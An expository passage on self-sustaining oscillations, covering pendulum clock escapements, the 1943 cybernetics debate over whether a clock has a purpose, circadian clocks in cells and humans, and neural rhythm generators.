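An outside rhythm can correct the lag if its effect depends on the oscillator's phase. Suppose that a brief sideways push of size 0.5 arrives every 24 hours and the oscillator, again without shear, has a natural period of 24 hours. The push does not change the timing of an oscillator at phase 0. It delays an oscillator in the first half of its cycle and advances one in the second half, so an oscillator that is an hour ahead or an hour behind is only 40 minutes off after one push. Each further push reduces the error by about a third, leaving less than six minutes after six pushes in all.

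Guevara and Glass express this process as a map from the phase before one push to the phase before the next:

next phase = new phase after the push + time until the next push.

Phase is measured modulo the period. A fixed point of this map is a phase that repeats from one push to the next. It attracts nearby phases if the slope of the map there is between −1 and 1, because each push then shrinks small deviations. In the 24-hour example, the slope at phase 0 is 2/3, so each push reduces a small error by about a third. Random shifts of 5 minutes a day therefore no longer accumulate, and the typical error levels off at just under 7 minutes. At 12 hours the slope is 2, so an oscillator slightly off that phase moves further away with each push.

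The outside rhythm's period can differ from the oscillator's own. If the pushes come every 23 hours, each one eventually arrives about three hours before phase 0 and advances the oscillator by one hour. But a push of this size can shift the phase by at most two hours, so the pushes can keep the oscillator to one cycle per push only if they come 22 to 26 hours apart.

Outside that range, the two rhythms may lock in other ratios or not lock at all. Guevara and Glass found that with pushes of size 0.95, the oscillator completed one cycle per push when the interval between pushes was 0.9 of its natural period, and two cycles for every three pushes when the interval was 0.65. At 0.75, the two rhythms never settled into a repeating pattern. Stronger pushes, of size 1.13, produced chaotic timing at an interval of 0.65.

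Even when an oscillator locks to an outside rhythm, it regains its timing only relative to that rhythm. If every push from some day onward arrives an hour late, the oscillator shifts over the following cycles until it is also an hour late.

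## The escapement clock

A pendulum clock runs without an outside rhythm. Its energy comes from a weight that sinks steadily over several days. The escapement, a linkage between the pendulum and the gears, lets the pendulum's swing control when each small portion of that energy arrives.

### One period of the pendulum

The weight hangs from a cord wound around a drum, and gears pass its pull from the drum to a toothed escape wheel. In the common anchor escapement, a piece with two arms sits above the wheel and rocks with the pendulum. One arm or the other blocks the wheel nearly all the time.

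Suppose the pendulum is at the left end of its swing and one arm is holding a tooth. The pendulum falls toward the middle, losing a little energy to friction. Near the middle, the arm slides off the tooth. As it slides, the tooth presses on the arm's slanted end and pushes the pendulum the way it is already going. The wheel then jumps forward by half the space between two teeth, until the other arm catches it with a tick. The pendulum rises to the right and swings back, and the same thing happens with the arms' roles reversed. The wheel advances by one tooth each full period, so a wheel with 30 teeth and a pendulum with a two-second period turns once per minute. Further gears drive the hands.

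*Numerical analysis of grasshopper escapement* (2021) describes two functions of the mechanism: tying the clock's speed to the pendulum's period and replacing the energy lost to friction. The shape of the parts determines where in the swing the push comes, so the push is late if the pendulum is late.

The push can be very small. A 5 kg weight that sinks 1.5 metres in eight days releases about 74 joules, or 0.2 millijoules per two-second period, and the gears lose some of that before it reaches the pendulum.

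### A steady source and a self-timed push

An oscillation is self-sustained if it draws its energy from a steady source at times determined by the system's own state. According to *Auto oscillation* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, it is typical of all such systems that the source is constant but the energy it delivers varies periodically.

The Soviet physicist Aleksandr Andronov called them self-oscillators, and in 1929 he identified their motion with stable limit cycles. *Poincare's forgotten conferences on wireless telegraphy* (2014) points out that he gave no proof, and that Poincaré had made the same connection about twenty years earlier in work that Andronov probably hadn't read.

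Two other pendulums help show what is special about the clock. One has no friction and needs no added energy to keep swinging. The other has friction, and a periodic outside force pushes it at times that do not depend on its position.

| | Source of energy | Size of the swing after a bump | Timing after a bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frictionless pendulum | none needed | stays changed | stays changed |
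| Pendulum driven by an outside rhythm | the outside rhythm | returns | returns to step with the rhythm |
| Pendulum clock | a sinking weight | returns | stays changed |

If the outside rhythm slows a little, the driven pendulum slows with it. A heavier weight on the clock makes each push stronger, but the pushes still come once or twice per swing, at nearly the same rate.

### The energy map

A pendulum making small swings obeys a nearly linear equation, and a linear equation cannot determine the amplitude of an oscillation. *The thermodynamics of clocks* (2020) addresses how a limit cycle can then occur. The escapement makes the system nonlinear because its push does not grow in proportion to the swing. The limit cycle forms at the amplitude where the work done by the escapement equals the energy lost to friction.

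The simplest way to see this is to follow the pendulum's energy E from one period to the next. Suppose that friction leaves a fraction q of the energy after each period, and that the escapement then adds a fixed amount K:

E(next) = qE + K.

The energy stays the same from period to period only if E = K/(1 − q). Call this value E*. Subtracting it from both sides gives

E(next) − E* = q(E − E*),

so each period multiplies any deviation by q. This is a Poincaré map for the clock, and q is the Floquet multiplier across the cycle.

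With q = 0.9 and K = 1, the energy settles at 10, where friction removes 1 unit per period and the escapement puts 1 back. If a bump raises the energy to 20, friction removes 2 units, the escapement still adds only 1, and the energy falls to 19. If a bump lowers it to 5, friction removes half a unit, the escapement adds 1, and the energy rises to 5.5. A deviation halves in about seven periods and falls below 1 per cent of its initial size in 44, which is 88 seconds for a pendulum with a two-second period. If the pendulum loses only a thousandth of its energy per period, the same reduction takes 4,603 periods, or about two and a half hours.

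Andronov's own clock model differs in its friction. In the map above, the loss is proportional to the energy, as it is for slow motion through a thick fluid. Andronov and his colleagues assumed dry friction, the rubbing of solid parts, whose force does not depend on speed. They proved that the clock then has a stable limit cycle, according to *Huygens synchronization of two pendulum clocks* (2014), which builds on their model. *Huygens synchronisation of three clocks equidistant from each other* (2019) uses the same model and gives the loss per cycle as 4μ units of speed, where μ measures the friction. The escapement then adds a fixed kinetic energy of h²/2. If v is the speed just after one push, the speed just after the next is therefore

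v(next) = √((v − 4μ)² + h²),

which settles at v = 2μ + h²/(8μ). For example, if 4μ = 1 and h² = 19, the speed settles at 10. Friction reduces it to 9 in each cycle, and the push restores it because 9² + 19 = 10². Small deviations shrink by a factor of 0.9 per cycle, the same as in the simpler map.

The escapement need not add the same energy every time. In the model in *The thermodynamics of clocks*, it does more work when the swing is larger. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes a pendulum in a viscous medium, driven by a constant force that always acts in the direction of motion. Doubling the swing doubles the distance over which the force acts, and so doubles its work. The drag also doubles and acts over twice the distance, so the energy lost quadruples. The swing therefore grows or shrinks toward the one size at which the work equals the loss.

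Changing the clock's parts, unlike bumping the pendulum, alters the energy at which the pendulum settles. A heavier weight that doubles K raises this energy from 10 to 20, and thicker oil that lowers q to 0.88 reduces it to about 8.3. In Flint's terms, the clock is robust to changes in its swing but not to changes in its weight or oil.

These maps also simplify the mechanism by treating each push as a fixed addition and ignoring the vibration of the wheel and anchor. *Numerical analysis of grasshopper escapement* studies the pendulum and escapement together and finds that the coupled system can behave chaotically.

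### Why many clocks need a push to start

If the energy is zero, the simple map gives an energy of K for the next period, so the modelled clock would start by itself. Many real clocks do not start by themselves, because a pendulum that barely moves never releases a tooth. *Synchronization of clocks and metronomes* (2020) models the escapement as a series of instantaneous impulses and varies a critical angle, among other quantities.

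The energy map can also include a threshold. Suppose the escapement pushes only if the energy at the start of the period is at least 4. A swing that starts with energy 3 gets no push, so its energy falls to 2.7, then 2.43, and eventually to nothing. If the swing starts with energy 4, its energy grows to 4.6, then 5.14, and approaches 10.

Rest is now a second attractor. Its basin is all energies below 4, and the cycle's basin is all energies from 4 upward. The clock recovers from a bump that reduces its energy to 5, but not from one that reduces it to 3. If someone stops the pendulum by hand, the clock stays stopped until someone restarts it. In a smooth model without the sudden threshold, a repelling limit cycle would separate the two basins.

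The running cycle's energy must also be above the threshold. If the weight is so light that K is 0.3, gain and loss would balance at an energy of 3, which is too small to release a tooth. After a strong push, the clock runs for a while, but its swing shrinks until the energy drops below 4 and it stops.

Andronov's model needs no added threshold, because dry friction can stop a slow pendulum. In the numerical example, a pendulum with a speed of 1 or less stops before it reaches the next push. A slightly faster one gets the push, which raises its speed above 4.3, and then approaches the limit cycle. The boundary is at a tenth of the final speed, or a hundredth of the final energy.

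Two models can predict the same motion for a running clock but differ in whether they predict that it stops. *Synchronization of Huygens' clocks and the Poincare method* (2011) studies two clocks on a shared frame, which pass energy back and forth, so one pendulum's swing may temporarily fall well below its usual size. The paper models each escapement with a van der Pol term, which adds energy to even the smallest swing. It warns that if the escapement engaged only above a threshold, the same exchange could stop one of the clocks.

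### The swing and the hands

A bump usually changes both the width of the clock's swing and its asymptotic phase, and only the width recovers. One cause of the phase shift is circular error, the pendulum's form of shear, in which a wider swing takes slightly longer. For a swing of *a* radians to each side, the period is longer than that of a very small swing by a fraction of about *a*²/16.

Suppose that in the clock with q = 0.9, the usual swing is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, to each side. A bump that doubles the energy also doubles a². The excess in a² then shrinks by a tenth each period, and the pendulum runs slow until it is gone. By the time the swing is back to normal, the clock has fallen about 3 thousandths of a second behind, plus any shift the bump caused directly.

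A lasting change in the drive has a larger effect, because it makes the clock run at the wrong rate. If each push delivers 10 per cent more energy, circular error alone makes this clock lose a further 1.35 seconds a day. In a real clock the push also disturbs the pendulum's timing directly, and *Numerical analysis of grasshopper escapement* focuses on how this second error interacts with circular error.

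The difference between swing and timing is clearest in the hands. Their joint with the gears can slip, so the owner can set them without touching the pendulum. If someone moves them ten minutes ahead, the pendulum swings as before and the hands advance at the same rate, but they stay ten minutes fast.

Moving the hands forward ten minutes puts the clock in the state it would have reached by itself ten minutes later, except for the height of the weight, because ten minutes is exactly 300 periods of a two-second pendulum. The pendulum and hands together repeat their motion every twelve hours, so the change moves the clock along this loop. The correct time at any moment corresponds to one position on the loop, and a shift along the loop is the only kind the clock does not correct.

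### The 1943 argument against the clock

The clock was an early test case in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. One of the field's founding papers grew out of wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were developing a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was unsuccessful, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between an actual state and an intended one.

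In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the view that all machines are purposeful, using the clock as a counterexample. They accept that people design clocks for a purpose and that clocks move in an orderly way, but they find "no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives".

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a target-seeking torpedo as its example of a machine with a purpose of its own. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For the torpedo, that condition is contact with a ship. If the ship turns, the signals from it change and the torpedo turns too. The paper calls this negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error relative to the goal controls the behaviour.

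Whether the argument against the clock works depends on the proposed target. It works if that target is a final state, because a pendulum clock reaches a final state only when it stops, and hardly anyone would call that its goal.

The argument also counts against treating the correct time as the clock's goal. Showing noon at noon has the right form for a goal under the 1943 definition, because it would be a correlation in time with another event. But the pendulum clock receives no signal about the time of day, so an error in its hands persists.

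Against a final cycle, the argument fails. With the threshold included, the energy map leads from every starting energy of at least 4 to the same swing, with an energy of 10, and returns there after bumps that stay above the threshold. In each period the energy changes by

K − (1 − q)E = −0.1(E − 10).

The change is proportional to the error and opposite in sign. A controller that measured the swing and corrected a tenth of the error each period would produce the same sequence of energies.

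No part of the clock measures an error, which one could raise as an objection. But Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignore internal structure and examine only what goes into an object and what comes out. An observer who recorded only the swings could not tell the clock from one with a controller that measures an error.

A stronger objection is that the swing's target involves no other object. The torpedo changes course when the ship moves, but nothing outside the clock plays the ship's role. This difference may be reason enough to deny the clock a goal in the 1943 sense, which requires a correlation with another object. But the stated reason for excluding the clock is that it has no final condition.

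The paper's examples make it hard to read "final" as "at rest". One is a machine that follows a moving light. The machine may have to keep moving for as long as the light does, and it reaches a lasting relation to the light. A clock's settled swing is likewise a condition that the clock reaches and maintains while its parts keep moving.

The 1943 paper treats oscillation as a failure of feedback. A machine following a moving light may overshoot it, swing back too far, overshoot again by more, and miss the light altogether. The paper compares this with a patient with cerebellar disease, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. It does not discuss oscillations that settle to a fixed size, as the clock's does.

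### Taylor's criticism and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticizes the 1943 paper for never defining "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. In a more precise sense, the relation must be constant, and one of Taylor's examples is the relation between the hands of a clock. Neither sense excludes the clock, so the paper's argument depends on the words "final condition".

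In their reply to Taylor, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) acknowledge that he also objected to the claim that a system may reach a final condition. They give the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask, in a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical senses and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. The example supports their view that machines and people can be purposeful in the same sense, but it does not help decide whether a cycle can be a final condition, because the car's goal, like the torpedo's, is to reach another object.

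Taylor also saw a difficulty in identifying the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly introducing human purposes, and this criticism applies directly to the clock. People buy clocks to tell the time, which suggests that the goal is the correct time. But a pendulum clock corrects the size of its swing, not errors in the time. Most owners care about the swing only because the clock needs it to run. The target therefore depends on whether we choose it by what people want or by what the motion returns to.

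Defining a system's target as the motion it returns to after a push still excludes the satellite, which does not go back to its old orbit. Under this definition, the clock's target does not depend on what anyone wants the clock for, but the definition does not show that the target should be called a purpose.

The two answers are closer for a radio-controlled clock. It sets its hands by a time signal from a transmitter, so if someone moves them ten minutes ahead, the clock moves them back after it next receives the signal. Showing the correct time is then a correlation with an outside event, and the clock uses outside signals to reduce its error, so by the 1943 definition it has the goal that the pendulum clock lacks.

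## Circadian clocks

Animals, plants, fungi and some bacteria have internal rhythms with a period of about a day. These circadian rhythms continue in constant darkness, but daylight sets their timing. In the cells that produce them, the amounts and chemical states of certain proteins change over each cycle. Biologists can follow two such mechanisms step by step.

### Clock genes in animal cells

To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into RNA (transcription) and then builds the protein from the copy (translation). *Persistent Cell-Autonomous Circadian Oscillations in Fibroblasts Revealed by Six-Week Single-Cell Imaging* (Leise, Wang and colleagues, 2012) outlines how mammalian cells turn this process into a clock. Two proteins, BMAL1 and CLOCK, pair up and activate the genes *Period* and *Cryptochrome*. The cell makes the corresponding proteins, which form complexes, enter the nucleus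 and inhibit their own genes. Production falls, but the existing proteins keep blocking the genes for several hours, until the cell has broken them down. Transcription then increases again.

Without a delay, such feedback could simply hold the protein at a steady level. Herzel, Lilienthal and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical chronobiology of circadian timing*, put the effective delay at about a quarter of the period, or six hours. A simple equation shows why a quarter is the natural value. Let x be the difference between the protein's level and its balance level, and suppose the cell corrects the difference that existed τ hours ago:

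dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

If τ is 6 hours and k is 2π/24 per hour, a cosine wave with a period of 24 hours solves the equation exactly. If k is smaller, oscillations die out, and if it is larger, they grow. In a cell they cannot grow forever, because transcription cannot fall below zero or exceed some maximum rate. Small oscillations therefore grow and large ones shrink until the rhythm settles at a size in between. The rhythm in these cells comes from overshooting feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues treated as a fault in a machine.

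The feedback must be strong enough to sustain an oscillation. *Quantification of Circadian Rhythms in Single Cells* (Westermark, Welsh and colleagues, 2009) cites the Goodwin model, a standard model of a gene that represses itself. The model cannot sustain an oscillation if its Hill coefficient, which measures how sharply repression sets in, is below 8. With a coefficient of 8, doubling the repressor from the level that halves production cuts production by a further factor of nearly 130. Adding steps to the loop lowers the required coefficient.

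The energy comes from the cell's metabolism. The cell uses ATP, the molecule that powers most of its chemical work, to make RNA and protein that it soon destroys. Without this turnover, their levels would stop changing.

### Three bacterial proteins in a test tube

Biologists found similar feedback loops in so many organisms that they came to see transcription and translation as the source of circadian rhythms. In 2005, Nakajima and colleagues found an exception in cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria. *Monomer-Shuffling and Allosteric Transition in KaiC Circadian Oscillation* recounts how they mixed three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, with ATP. The number of phosphate groups on KaiC rose and fell in a circadian rhythm, even though the mixture contained no DNA or messenger RNA and the amounts of protein stayed constant.

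KaiC is a ring of six identical units, each with two sites that can carry a phosphate group, one on the amino acid threonine and one on serine. Lee and Hyeon (2025), in *Physical Constraints on the Rhythmicity of the Biological Clock*, analyse a model with the following cycle:

1. KaiA stimulates KaiC to add a phosphate group at the threonine site and then one at the serine site.
2. KaiC with both groups changes shape, which lets KaiB bind to it.
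3. The resulting complex captures KaiA. Without free KaiA, KaiC loses the threonine phosphate and then the serine phosphate.
4. As the serine phosphate disappears, KaiA becomes free and the cycle starts again.

In the model, each unit of KaiC that has only the serine phosphate captures two units of KaiA. If the mixture contains 1.3 micromoles of KaiA per litre, 0.65 micromoles per litre of this form of KaiC can capture all of it. All the KaiC in the tube draws on the same supply of KaiA, so molecules that lag behind lose their KaiA at the same moment as the others, which keeps the molecules in step. If each one cycled independently, they would drift apart and the overall rhythm would fade.

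The model also has a steady state, in which all concentrations remain constant. At suitable protein concentrations this state is unstable, so small deviations from it spiral outward. The fixed total amount of KaiC limits their growth, and in the simulations they settle into a regular oscillation. With KaiA at 1.3 micromoles per litre, this happens only if KaiC is between 2.55 and 5.71. A Hopf bifurcation occurs at each end of this range, where the steady state loses its stability and a small limit cycle appears around it. Lee and Hyeon argue that the narrow range explains why bacteria lose their rhythm when they make far too much Kai protein or none. The clock therefore corrects disturbances to the phosphate groups, but not large changes in the amounts of protein.

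ATP supplies the energy, at a rate of about 15 molecules per KaiC per day. As with the sinking weight of a pendulum clock, the supply in a closed tube eventually runs out. Precision also costs energy. Lee and Hyeon measure efficiency by the product

Q = (entropy produced per cycle, in units of Boltzmann's constant) × (variance of the period) / (mean period)².

For a given Q, halving the relative error in the period requires four times as much entropy production. No steadily driven clock can have a Q below 2, and the lowest value found for the Kai clock was about 460.

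### Temperature compensation

The period of a circadian clock stays nearly constant over a wide range of temperatures, even though most chemical reactions speed up as they get warmer. If a rise of 10 degrees doubled the rate of every reaction in the clock, the period would fall from 24 hours to 12. *Circadian rhythms revealed* lists this stability, called temperature compensation, among the basic properties of circadian rhythms. The Kai clock has the property even in a test tube, as Mori, Williams and colleagues (2007) note in *Elucidating the Ticking of an In Vitro Circadian Clockwork*, so it does not depend on the rest of the cell.

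If warming speeds up every reaction, compensation is possible only if some of them lengthen the period when they run faster. To see this, let cᵢ be the percentage by which the period shortens when reaction i alone speeds up by 1 per cent. Speeding up all the reactions by 1 per cent shortens the period by 1 per cent, so these numbers add up to 1. If warming speeds up reaction i by sᵢ per cent, the period stays the same, for small changes, when

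c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … = 0.

When every sᵢ is positive, at least one cᵢ must be negative. For example, suppose one group of reactions has a combined c of 2 and another has −1. The effects cancel if warming speeds up the first group by 1 per cent and the second by 2 per cent.

*Period Homeostasis Near Hopf Bifurcation* (2026) develops a general theory of such cancellation that does not require knowing the molecular mechanism. In its simulations of a simple mammalian clock, the period barely changes in some parameter ranges. This shows that compensation is possible in such a model, but does not identify the reactions responsible for it in a real animal.

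A change in temperature can make a circadian oscillation settle at a different amplitude, even if the period stays the same, just as a heavier weight can in a pendulum clock. It can also shift the phase. Herzel and colleagues name temperature, light and feeding as signals that can set a circadian clock.

### Measuring the human period

A person's internal period is hard to measure because even ordinary room light can shift the clock. *Stability, precision, and near-24-hour period of the human circadian pacemaker* (Czeisler, Duffy and colleagues, 1999) reviews earlier studies that reported activity rhythms with periods of 13 to 65 hours and a median of 25.2 hours. The light in those studies was bright enough to distort the results.

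The usual solution is forced desynchrony, in which participants live on days too long or too short for their body clocks to synchronize with. *Circadian regulation of slow waves in human sleep* describes a ten-day protocol with 28-hour days. Participants spent 9 hours 20 minutes of each day in bed in the dark and the rest in light below 5 lux, with no way of knowing the time. The body clock then runs at its own pace, so sleep and light fall at every point of its cycle, and the advances and delays that the light causes should roughly cancel.

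Czeisler and colleagues followed the rhythms of melatonin, core body temperature and cortisol in young and older adults. The average period was 24.18 hours in both groups. *Circadian rhythms revealed* gives the variation between people as 0.55 per cent, or about 8 minutes.

Usmani, Dijk and Skeldon (2024) point out in *Mathematical Analysis of Light-sensitivity Related Challenges in Assessment of the Intrinsic Period* that blind people whose clocks run freely have an average period of 24.50 hours, compared with 24.15 hours for sighted people in forced desynchrony. This 21-minute difference casts doubt on the assumption that the forced desynchrony schedule removes the effect of light. By either estimate, though, the average human period is longer than a day.

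### Entrainment by daylight

Without daylight, a clock with a period of 24.18 hours would run about 11 minutes later each day and be half a cycle out after 67 days. In most people daylight prevents this by shifting the clock, a process that biologists call entrainment. Light late in the night or early in the morning moves the clock earlier, while light in the evening moves it later. In a steady rhythm the net shift has to make up the difference between the internal period and the length of the day:

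daily advance = 24.18 − 24 = 0.18 hours.

For a person with a period of 24.50 hours, the daily advance has to be half an hour.

A simple model shows how the body clock finds the right alignment. Let L be the number of hours by which it is late, compared with the alignment at which a day's light has no net effect. Suppose daylight advances the clock by sin(2πL/24) hours, so that the largest possible shift is one hour. From one day to the next,

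L(next) = L + 0.18 − sin(2πL/24).

The lateness stays constant at 0.69 hours, or 41 minutes. If the clock is later than this, light advances it by more than 11 minutes a day and it catches up. If it is earlier, the advance is smaller and the clock drifts back. A small deviation from 41 minutes shrinks by about a quarter each day.

The internal period therefore affects when someone's body clock reaches a given phase. With a period of 24.50 hours, the model's clock settles two hours late instead of 41 minutes late. Herzel and colleagues report that morning types have periods about 0.2 hours shorter than other people but get up about 1.5 hours earlier. In the model, that difference in period moves the clock by only 46 minutes, but if the largest daily shift is half an hour, the same difference moves it by 94 minutes. A late body clock can also lead people to turn on lamps and open curtains later,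 which delays their exposure to light and makes the difference larger still.

The largest shift also limits the day lengths a clock can adjust to. In *Intrinsic near-24-h pacemaker period determines limits of circadian entrainment*, Wright, Hughes and colleagues (2001) studied people for up to 55 days in light of about 1.5 lux. Most stayed in step with a 24-hour day, but not with days of 23.5 or 24.6 hours. For a clock with the average period, these day lengths require daily shifts of 0.18, 0.68 and 0.42 hours, respectively. The results therefore fit a largest shift between 0.18 and 0.42 hours in this light.

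Brighter light extends the range of day lengths to which the human clock can entrain. In *Plasticity of the Intrinsic Period of the Human Circadian Timing System*, Scheer, Wright and colleagues (2007) entrained participants to the 24.65-hour Martian day using about 450 lux in the second half of their waking hours. Afterwards, the participants' internal periods were slightly longer than after a schedule of 23.5-hour days, so entrainment can also slightly change the clock's own period.

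### A six-hour time-zone change

If a traveller flies six time zones east and immediately follows the local pattern of light, the body clock in the model is six hours behind its usual alignment with the day. After a flight six time zones west, it is six hours ahead.

| Days after the flight | Remaining error, east (hours) | Remaining error, west (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
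| 3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Recovery is faster after the westward flight because the clock already tends to drift later. The model has a second, unstable balance point when the clock is about 11.3 hours late. A clock slightly later than that keeps drifting later through the rest of the cycle until it reaches its usual alignment.

The flight changes only the body clock's relation to the local day, and an isolated clock would never correct that error. Having the right phase at the right time of day is therefore a target that belongs to the clock and the daylight together. In the state space of this combined system, the target is a closed path on which the body clock stays 41 minutes late. The clock adjusts to the sun without affecting it.

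This target is useful to organisms. Herzel and colleagues cite experiments in which cyanobacteria grew faster when their clock's period matched that of the light cycle. In Lee and Hyeon's model, a Kai clock with a period of about 21 hours locks to a 24-hour day if light changes the KaiA-related reaction rates by more than about 10 per cent, but not if it changes them by only 5 per cent.

Like the radio-controlled clock, an entrained body clock also has a goal by the 1943 definition of Rosenblueth and colleagues.

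### Light that suppresses the rhythm

Stronger light can disrupt a circadian rhythm as well as shift it. Fruit flies emerge from their pupal cases mostly around dawn, and a population kept in the dark continues to emerge in daily bursts. In experiments published in 1970, Winfree synchronized the clocks of many pupae by moving them from constant light into darkness. He then gave each batch one pulse of dim blue light, varying its length and timing. Most pulses shifted the rhythm, but a pulse of about 50 seconds, given 6.8 hours after the start of darkness, almost abolished it, and the flies emerged at all hours. Winfree's theory had led him to look for this phaseless point.

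Experiments on people suggest something similar. *Bright light induction of strong (type 0) resetting* (1989) reports 45 trials in which participants had five hours of bright light in each of three successive cycles. The responses showed strong resetting, so some weaker exposure should bring the rhythm close to its phaseless point.

In *Light-induced suppression of endogenous circadian amplitude in humans* (1991), Jewett, Kronauer and Czeisler tested shorter exposures and found that well-timed bright light greatly reduced the amplitude of the rhythm, in some people almost to zero. The patent *Assessment and modification of circadian phase and amplitude* describes a schedule meant to do this in less than about 36 hours. It combines eight to twelve hours of darkness around the daily maximum of body temperature with bright light around the minimum.

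The average signal from many cells can be flat because their clocks have stopped or because the cells are oscillating out of step. Researchers have to record single cells to tell these cases apart.

### Damped oscillators driven by noise

Recordings of single cells raise a more basic doubt about whether the rhythm is a limit cycle. A damped oscillator, such as a pendulum with friction and no escapement, returns to rest after a push. But the random timing of chemical reactions in a cell would keep pushing such an oscillator away from rest. The oscillator responds most strongly near its own frequency, so random pushes can produce a fairly regular rhythm.

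The average size of this rhythm even recovers from disturbances. Let R be the mean square distance from rest over many identical cells, λ the damping rate and D the strength of the noise. Then

dR/dt = D − 2λR.

From any starting value, R approaches D/2λ. The energy of the pendulum clock settles in the same way, but the clock's escapement pushes in time with each swing. Because noise pushes at random, the amplitude in a single cell varies greatly. Without noise, the damped rhythm decays to a fixed point.

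Westermark and colleagues tried to determine whether the clocks in individual mouse neurons and fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) were damped or self-sustained. The cells glowed in proportion to the activity of a clock gene. For each cell, they fitted both a damped and a self-sustained model, simulated each fitted model 1,000 times, and rejected a model if more than 95 per cent of the simulations gave better fits than the real data. They rejected the damped model for 5.1 per cent of neurons and the self-sustained one for 4.2 per cent. A correct model would fail this test about 5 per cent of the time, so the neuron results did not favour either model. For fibroblasts, they rejected the damped and self-sustained models in 17 and 18 per cent of cells, respectively.

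Longer recordings have not settled whether the rhythms are self-sustained. Leise and colleagues recorded 80 mouse fibroblasts for six weeks. Only 10 were clearly rhythmic in every three-day stretch, but all 80 were rhythmic over three weeks or more. A rhythm that lasts six weeks is not necessarily self-sustained, because noise can keep a damped oscillator going for just as long. The test used by Westermark and colleagues was inconclusive for these recordings too. Leise and colleagues then fitted a modified Goodwin model, which placed about 81 per cent of cells in a group on the self-sustained side of the Hopf bifurcation and 19 per cent in a group on the damped side. This favours limit cycles in most cells, but the result depends on the model, and both groups lie close to the bifurcation.

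The evidence is better for the Kai clock. A tenth of a millilitre of the test-tube mixture, with 3.4 micromoles of KaiC per litre, contains about 200 trillion KaiC molecules. Random fluctuations in that number are less than one part in ten million, far too small to drive a visible rhythm. A slowly fading oscillation could look self-sustained for a few days, but Herzel and colleagues report that the rhythm in living cyanobacteria remains stable for months.

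Li, LiWang and Subramaniam (2025), in *Reconstitution of circadian clock in synthetic cells reveals principles of timekeeping*, put the Kai proteins inside artificial membrane bubbles. The clock kept worse time in smaller bubbles and in those with less protein, as expected if noise disturbs a cycle that exists without it. This does not rule out a noise-driven rhythm, because too much noise spoils that as well. In Lee and Hyeon's model, just beyond the Hopf bifurcation, a noise-driven rhythm is most regular in a volume of about 4 cubic micrometres, the size of a sphere 2 micrometres across, and has a period of only about 10 hours.

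In *Environmental and molecular noise buffering by the cyanobacterial clock in individual cells*, Eremina, Schwall and colleagues (2025) tracked single bacteria and found that the clock stayed robust without its known regulators. This suggests that the Kai proteins themselves keep it stable.

It remains unclear whether the clocks in single animal cells would keep oscillating without noise. *Reconstructing Noisy Gene Regulation Dynamics Using Extrinsic-Noise-Driven Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) models the rhythm of a clock gene as a damped oscillator sustained by noise. Herzel and colleagues likewise conclude that many single mammalian cells are better described as weak or noisy oscillators than as strong limit cycles, although Herzel also co-wrote the 2009 study. *Origin of the clock in Neurospora crassa* reports circadian rhythms in 868 recordings of fungal cells in droplets,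 with phases that varied between cells. Such recordings show that isolated cells can be rhythmic, but they don't show whether the rhythm depends on noise.

Disturbing the cells could show more clearly whether they are damped oscillators or have limit cycles. In the fits by Westermark and colleagues, a disturbance halves in about 21 hours if the cell is a damped oscillator, but in 3.2 hours if it has a limit cycle. Herzel and colleagues therefore call for long recordings of single cells combined with brief pulses, to measure how quickly the amplitude recovers.

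Damped cells can still produce a limit cycle together. The main clock in the mammalian brain, the suprachiasmatic nucleus, has about 20,000 neurons that exchange signals. Suppose each cell's deviation from rest decays at rate λ, but signals from the other cells add to it at a rate g times their average deviation. The average deviation then changes at the net rate g − λ. If g is larger than λ, a small shared rhythm grows until the cells' responses reach their limits.

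Experiments support this picture. Westermark and colleagues cite mutant neurons that have no rhythm when separated but produce a sustained rhythm together. Leise and colleagues write that the rhythm in slices of normal tissue can last well over a year, and that its period varies from cycle to cycle about a tenth as much as it does in separated neurons.

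## Rhythm generators and walking

Walking, chewing and breathing also depend on cells that produce a rhythm together, but these rhythms repeat every second or few seconds. They come from central pattern generators, which are networks of nerve cells that produce rhythmic output without rhythmic input.

In 1911 the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown reported that a cat's ankle muscles still contracted in alternation, as they do in walking, after he had cut its spinal cord and the leg's sensory nerves. Later experimenters removed the spinal cord of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and kept it alive in a dish. With a constant concentration of an excitatory amino acid in the bath, the nerves on the left and right sides fired alternately, as they do in swimming. The spinal cord produced this rhythm without a brain, muscles or sense organs, though in an intact animal signals from the body still adjust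 it.

### Two cells that take turns

Graham Brown proposed that two groups of cells inhibit each other and that the active group tires. A small model shows how this can work. Suppose that two cells receive steady excitation, and that whichever one is active silences the other. The active cell's fatigue rises toward 1 and the silent cell's fatigue falls toward 0, each with a time constant of one second. The gap g between them, active minus silent, then obeys

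dg/dt = 1 − g.

Suppose also that the silent cell takes over when g reaches 0.5. The switch reverses the sign of the gap, which then takes ln(1.5/0.5) = 1.1 seconds to climb from −0.5 back to 0.5. The cells therefore switch roles every 1.1 seconds, and a full cycle takes 2.2 seconds, although neither cell would oscillate alone.

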